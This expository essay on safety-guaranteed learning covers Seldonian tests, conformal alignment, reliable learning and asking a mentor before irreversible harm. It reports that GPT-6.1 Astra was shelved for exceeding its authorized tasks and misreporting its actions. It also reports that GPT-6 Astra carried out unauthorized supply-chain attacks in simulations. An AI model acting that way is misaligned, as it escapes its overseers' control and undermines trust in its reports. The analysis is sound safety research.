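Some learning algorithms include a test and return nothing if their candidate fails it. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call them Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. The user chooses a measure g of undesirable behaviour, scaled so that a solution is acceptable if g is at most zero, and a failure probability δ. A typical Seldonian algorithm then works as follows:

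1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to select a single candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the other part to compute an upper bound on the candidate's g that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most zero. Otherwise return "no solution found".

The guarantee is that

P[g(a(D)) ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − δ,

where a(D) is the output of algorithm a on random data D, and "no solution found" counts as acceptable. The user can then keep an existing system. This treats inaction as safe, which is reasonable for a company that can continue without a new assistant but not for every emergency.

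The probability refers to repeated runs on new data, including those that return no policy. If no policy in the class is acceptable and δ is 5%, the algorithm may still return a policy on up to 5% of data sets. Every policy it returns in that case is unacceptable, even though the guarantee holds. An algorithm that never returns a policy also satisfies the guarantee.

In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 students in Brazil from nine entrance exam scores. Three standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two versions of the Seldonian algorithm kept the average prediction errors for men and women within 0.05 of each other, with a guarantee of approximately 95%.

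Such guarantees can require a lot of data. In one experiment with invented job applicants, the algorithm had to predict each applicant's aptitude while keeping the average errors for two groups within 0.1 of each other, with 95% confidence. A strict version needed about 300,000 applicants before it returned a solution more often than not. A version that used approximate statistical tests, which Thomas and colleagues call quasi-Seldonian, needed about 10,000. The preprint *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) recommends quasi-Seldonian algorithms as a compromise because strict versions tend to need too much data.

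With 10,000 applicants, the strict version therefore usually returns "no solution found" even though the class contains an acceptable rule. It would return the same output if no such rule existed. Thomas and colleagues describe such a case for the same applicants, in which the user also wants the two groups' average predictions to be nearly equal. The gap between the groups' average predictions, minus the gap between their average errors, equals the gap between their average actual aptitudes. If the actual averages differ by 1, no prediction rule can keep both of the other gaps below 0.5. A Seldonian algorithm should then return "no solution found" with high probability, however much data it has.

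### Safety tests for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply the procedure to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They train one model to score responses for helpfulness and another to score them for harm. They then train the candidate to be helpful while keeping a pessimistic estimate of its average harm score below a limit, and test it on prompts they had set aside.

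In 30 trials with δ = 10%, every candidate passed the safety test, and none proved unsafe on a large separate set of prompts. If the trials were independent, zero failures in 30 would rule out failure rates above about 9.5% with 95% confidence, which only just supports the guarantee. The trials don't show how the method behaves when it has to reject a candidate. The guarantee assumes that the average harm score is normally distributed and that users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test. It also covers only the score, which may miss harms that people would recognize.

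A failed training run is weak evidence that the class contains no qualifying policy. Chittepu and colleagues trained the language model Llama 3.2 3B under five limits on the harm score, using both their method and Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a safety test. Both methods produced safe models under the three loosest limits, but only their method did so under the two strictest. Both trained the same network, so the class contained safe policies that Safe RLHF failed to find. They ran only one trial for each limit, which is too few to compare the methods' reliability but enough to show that these policies existed, at least as measured by the harm score.

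A failed test may leave developers with little they can change if they did not train the model. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate a model that someone else has already trained.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model sometimes went beyond the tasks it was authorized to do and gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects. OpenAI could fall back on GPT-6 Astra, which it had already released, much as the user of a Seldonian algorithm can fall back on an earlier policy when the algorithm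 finds no solution.

The tests covered one trained model. The same network with different parameters might have passed, and OpenAI could look for such parameters by changing the training data, the rewards or the search. To show that no parameters would pass, OpenAI would need something like a certificate of infeasibility, including a bound on how far a policy it trains can be from the best one in the class.

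According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026), OpenAI faced a trade-off between making the model more persistent on difficult tasks and preventing unsafe or unauthorized actions. The assistant with a single pair of limits faced a similar trade-off, which disappeared once the class allowed separate limits for irreversible changes. A model could in principle persist with a difficult task but stop to ask before any step that exceeds its authorization. OpenAI's trade-off may therefore come from how it trained the model rather than from what the network can represent.

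GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor offers limited evidence that better behaviour is possible. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the article does not identify. The predecessor may still fail other evaluations, and it may come from a different class. Mint reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorized attacks on software supply chains. This evidence does not show whether OpenAI's class contains a model that would pass every test, but OpenAI could decide to withhold a model that had failed without knowing whether a better one existed.

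## Letting the system abstain or ask

A company can let its assistant hand some requests to a person and decide only the rest, rather than withhold the whole model as OpenAI did.

### A larger class

As before, 2% of requests may involve a lawsuit that the assistant cannot see, so no policy based on its three observations can meet an error threshold of 0.5%. Now the assistant can carry out a request, decline it or ask about it. A policy with two pairs of limits that asks about this 2% and decides the rest makes no errors of its own. If the person who answers knows about the lawsuit, the whole system has zero loss. The assistant only has to recognize the requests that it cannot decide reliably.

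The loss of such a system is

P(assistant acts and errs) + P(assistant asks and the person errs).

If the person gets 10% of these difficult requests wrong, the loss is 0.2%, which still meets the threshold, but at 30% the loss rises to 0.6% and no longer meets it. With a million requests a year, the person also has to answer 20,000 questions.

A method is proper relative to a class of policies if it always returns a member of that class. A method that produces the asking assistant is therefore improper relative to the two-pair policies but proper relative to the enlarged class. Proxy-boosting is also improper unless Π contains mixtures of its policies. But a mixture uses the same three observations as its members, so it could not meet the 0.5% threshold either.

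The enlarged class always contains a policy that asks about everything, and this policy is aligned whenever the person is. As with the policy that refuses everything, its presence makes it uninformative to show that the class contains an aligned policy. It is more useful to know how often the system has to ask.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a lower limit. Suppose a model errs on a share μ of inputs, and the company accepts an error rate of at most α among the outputs it releases. If the system releases a share p of outputs, then even if every withheld output was wrong, μ is at most αp + (1 − p). The share it withholds must therefore satisfy

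1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

In one of Kotte's tests, a model with 72 billion parameters had an average error of 24% when it picked out names in news text. To reduce the error to 10%, any method has to withhold at least 15.6% of the model's outputs. On a set of factual questions where five smaller models had an average error of 80%, the minimum to withhold is 78%. A system reaches the minimum only if it can tell exactly which outputs are bad.

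### Choosing which outputs to release

Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, leave the model as it is and select which of its outputs to release. Developers need some examples for which they can check whether the model's output is acceptable, for instance because an expert has written a reference answer. The method has four steps:

1. Split the checked examples in two, and use one part to train a predictor that scores how likely an output is to be acceptable.
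2. Use the predictor to score the n outputs in the other part, called the calibration set, and the m new outputs.
3. For each new output j, count the unacceptable calibration outputs that score at least as high. If there are b_j of them, compute p_j = (1 + b_j) / (n + 1).
4. Find the largest k for which at least k new outputs have a p_j of at most αk/m. Release those outputs, or none if there is no such k.

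Suppose there are 999 calibration outputs and 100 new outputs, and α = 5%. A new output that scores below three unacceptable calibration outputs has a p_j of 0.004. If 20 new outputs each have a p_j of at most 0.01, the method releases at least those 20, because 0.05 × 20/100 = 0.01.

The method keeps the false discovery rate at or below α. This rate is the expected share of unacceptable outputs among those released, where a batch with no releases counts as zero. The proof assumes that the calibration and new examples are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption.

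If a new output is unacceptable, p_j is its rank among the unacceptable outputs, divided by n + 1. At most r of the n + 1 examples can be unacceptable and rank among the top r, and each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the new one. The probability that output j is unacceptable and has p_j ≤ t is therefore at most t. If the method releases k outputs, each makes up 1/k of the release and has p_j ≤ αk/m, so it adds at most (αk/m)/k = α/m to the expected share of bad outputs. Together, the m new outputs add at most α. The full proof also accounts for k depending on the data.

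This argument does not depend on any property of the model or the predictor, so it needs no realizability assumption. If the predictor is poor, the p_j are large and the method releases little.

The guarantee is an average over batches. If every output of a model is wrong, the method may still release some of them in up to 5% of batches. A model that errs on 4% of outputs already meets a 5% target, so the method can release everything, including a decision to delete the only copy of a contract. *Conformal Alignment* bounds the chance that an output is both bad and low in p_j, and this bound is easy to meet when bad outputs are rare. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) compares new items only with calibration items that the model labelled wrongly, which gives its p-values a stronger guarantee that holds for each wrongly labelled item.

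### What a poor model releases

Gui and colleagues tested the method on 8,000 trivia questions. An answer counted as acceptable if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. In each of 500 runs, the method chose which of 500 new answers to release. It kept to its targets with both language models, but with a 5% target, it released about half of the acceptable answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat and almost none from OPT-13B.

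About a quarter of LLaMA's answers and half of OPT's were wrong. Kotte's formula would require withholding at least 21% of LLaMA's answers and 47% of OPT's. The method withheld roughly 60% of LLaMA's and nearly all of OPT's, so much of the withholding occurred because the predictor couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. A simpler rule, which released an answer if the model's estimated probability of being correct was at least 95%, missed the target error rate and released fewer acceptable answers.

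The result also depends on the definition of "acceptable". In a second experiment, a model wrote reports on chest X-rays, and a report counted as acceptable if it agreed with a radiologist's on at least 12 of 14 findings. A report that missed a tumour could therefore pass. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) allows a graded loss between 0 and 1, so some mistakes can count more than others.

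Bai and Jin also distinguish between limiting the expected loss per new case, with withheld cases counted as zero, and limiting the average loss per released case. With a limit of 1%, an assistant that receives 1,000 requests could carry out ten, get all ten wrong, and still meet the first target. The second target does not allow this on average. For the first target, they construct a nonnegative number E for each new case such that the expected product of E and the unknown loss is at most 1. If the limit is α, the system releases a case only if E ≥ 1/α. A released case then has a loss of at most α times that product, so the expected loss per new case is at most α.

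### When deployment differs from calibration

Suppose that during calibration the assistant carried out 800 of 1,000 requests and got 40 wrong, all of them irreversible, for an error rate of 5%. If requests like those 40 become five times as common and nothing else changes, the assistant carries out 960 requests and gets 200 wrong, or about 21%. The scores and the threshold have not changed, but the new requests are not exchangeable with the old ones.

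If developers know how the mix has changed, they can correct for it by giving each irreversible calibration request five times the weight of the others. Bai and Jin prove that their method's guarantee then still holds, if the right decision for each kind of request has not changed. When developers have to estimate the weights, the proof applies only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

An unrecognized change is more dangerous. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another on which the model's error rate exceeded the target. The error rate among released outputs still exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers, and a common method that adjusts the threshold during use did no better. A monitor with full feedback on the model's outputs certified none of the 16, which was correct. But full feedback requires reviewers to check every output, which saves them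 little time.

An agent that keeps learning during deployment violates exchangeability by design. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi (2026) proposes a guarantee for this case that holds at every moment of a single deployment, rather than on average over many deployments.

### Avoiding one kind of error

Conformal alignment takes a trained model as given. Reliable agnostic learning, which Kalai, Kanade and Mansour introduced in 2012, instead trains a policy to avoid one kind of error. For the office assistant, the dangerous error is carrying out an unwanted request, and the harmless one is declining a wanted request. The learner must return a policy π̂ with

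- a rate of dangerous errors of at most ε
- a rate of needless refusals at most ε above that of the best policy in Π that makes no dangerous errors.

The best policy overall may be much better than this benchmark. With a single pair of limits, every policy that carries out any of the wanted requests also carries out some harmful ones. The only benchmark is then a policy that carries out nothing of value, so the guarantee is useless. With two pairs, suppose the 2% of requests that may involve the lawsuit are also the most expensive ones the assistant would carry out. The class then contains a policy with a slightly lower cost limit that declines them all. This policy makes no dangerous errors and needlessly refuses 1% of requests.

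For a finite class, the learner can discard every policy that makes a dangerous error on the sample, then choose the remaining policy with the fewest needless refusals. The benchmark policy is never discarded, so the counting argument for the realizable setting applies to dangerous errors even though no policy in the class is perfect. For the million million two-pair policies, 659,000 requests are enough to bring the rate of needless refusals within one percentage point of the benchmark's. The same sample limits dangerous errors to about 0.005%, or 50 in a million requests. Each bound holds with 99% confidence.

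Combining two such learners gives a system that can ask. One learner returns a policy that almost never carries out an unwanted request, and the other returns a policy that almost never declines a wanted one. The system follows the policies when they agree and asks when they disagree, so it errs on at most 2ε of requests. In the example, the first policy declines the requests that may involve the lawsuit and the second carries them out. The system therefore asks about nearly the same 2% as the assistant at the beginning, even though no one told it which requests are unclear.

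According to *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021), reliable learning is no harder than agnostic learning, and developers can approximate it by giving dangerous errors a large weight in ordinary training. *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* (2014) suggests that reliable learning may even be easier, using the example of rules made of several alternative lists of conditions. When the inputs are uniformly distributed and the learner can ask for the right answer on inputs of its choice, a polynomial-time method can learn such rules reliably, while agnostic learning of the same rules was a notorious open problem.

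### Asking before irreversible harm

The methods so far limit how often a system errs, which is not enough if one error can do irreparable damage. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that never restarts. On each of T steps, the agent observes a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of causing a catastrophe, and the agent never observes that probability. As T grows, the agent should ask on a shrinking share of steps, and the total risk it adds to the mentor's should fall to zero. Ordinary online learning requires only the average loss per step to fall, so the total can keep growing.

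Without further assumptions, this is impossible. For example, suppose the numbers from 0 to 1 are split into 10,000 equal sections, each with its own safe action. The other action causes a catastrophe with a probability that rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. The agent must act on a million random numbers and may ask 1,000 questions, which cover at most a tenth of the sections. In the others it has to guess, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, while the mentor always avoids one.

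Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoid this result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class Π that an ordinary online learner could learn. For example, Π may have finite VC dimension d, as long as the situations do not concentrate too heavily in any small region. They also assume local generalization, which means that if the agent takes the action the mentor would choose in another situation at distance r, the risk differs from that of the mentor's action in the current situation by at most Lr, for some constant L.

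Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use a similar algorithm:

1. Ask the mentor on about k randomly chosen steps, and lower the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. On each step, use the weights to propose an action.
3. Take the proposed action if the mentor has chosen it in a recorded situation within distance r. Otherwise, ask and do what the mentor does.

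The first two steps limit the number of mistakes to the order of (T/k) · d ln k, and the third limits the added risk of each mistake to Lr. If n numbers describe a situation, the right choice of k and r gives

added risk of order L · d · ln T / T^(1/(2n+2)),

while the number of questions grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

With n, d and L all equal to 1 and constants ignored, 100 million steps require about a million questions. The agent makes about 1,400 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most one in 10,000, so the total added risk is at most about 0.14. Over a trillion steps, it makes about 21,000 mistakes, but each adds at most one in a million, so the total falls to about 0.02. The bound becomes impractical when a situation takes many numbers to describe. With n = 10, the share of steps with questions falls to 1% only after about 10⁴⁴ steps.

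The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to reward in environments with traps, where a wrong step could ruin everything that follows. The agent's average reward still approaches the mentor's. In the earlier example with two commands, the assistant would ask the mentor before trying either.

### When the mentor's policy is outside the class

Plaut and colleagues point out that their realizability assumption only requires the mentor's policy to be in Π, not to be good. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's guarantee starts from 5%.

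The assumption can also fail. Suppose the mentor declines every irreversible deletion, but every policy in Π uses a single pair of limits. The weights will then favour policies that propose to carry out cheap deletions. If the distance between situations takes reversibility into account, the agent finds no similar request that the mentor carried out, so it asks, and it keeps asking about every irreversible deletion. The inadequate class therefore takes up the mentor's time, but the agent does not delete the contract. The querying imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda deleted the contract in this situation because it asked only when its models disagreed.

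The protection depends on the distance measure. If the measure ignores reversibility, the deletion resembles harmless requests that the mentor carried out, so the agent goes ahead. Local generalization then fails, because two situations that the measure places very close together carry very different risks. The agent does not need to know L or have a full description of each situation, but it must recognize unfamiliar situations without error. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this is still a major open problem.

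### When declining does harm

Suppose an employee reports at night that an intruder is copying customer records and asks the assistant to wipe the server. Wiping it destroys work worth €50,000, which is a waste if the alarm is false. The person on call takes 20 minutes to answer, a delay that costs €200,000 if the alarm is real. If the assistant thinks the alarm is 50% likely to be real, wiping the server costs an average of €25,000 in needless damage, and waiting costs an average of €100,000. Waiting is the worse choice whenever the alarm is more than 20% likely to be real.

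All three methods would tend to wait here. Conformal alignment releases a decision only if its score is high, and the false discovery rate does not count the harm from withheld decisions. Emergencies are also rare in calibration data. If they make up one request in 10,000, a set of 999 examples has a 90% chance of containing none. Reliable learning requires treating one type of error as the dangerous one, but here both are dangerous, and the pair of policies would ask because the case is unclear. The theorems about mentors assume that help arrives before the agent has to act, so they do not cover a 20-minute delay.

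Developers can include the cost of waiting in the loss, so that the system weighs asking against the other actions instead of treating it as free. If p is the chance that the alarm is real, acting on it has an expected cost of €50,000 × (1 − p), and ignoring it has an expected cost of €200,000 × p. The lower of the two is highest at p = 20%, where both are €40,000, and being more cautious can't reduce it.

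If the assistant can also disconnect the server from the network, which costs €2,000, it can stop the copying without losing the work and gain time to ask. A company that relies on abstention therefore has to find a temporary measure like this for each kind of urgent request, or decide in advance what the assistant should do if nobody answers.

Abstention can also slow learning. UK AISI notes that letting agents abstain removes their responses to difficult inputs from training. It lists as an open problem how to let agents decline unsafe questions while the overseer still learns as much as possible and people's total regret remains bounded. The company would at least have to record what the person on call decided and why, or the next emergency will be just as unfamiliar to the assistant.
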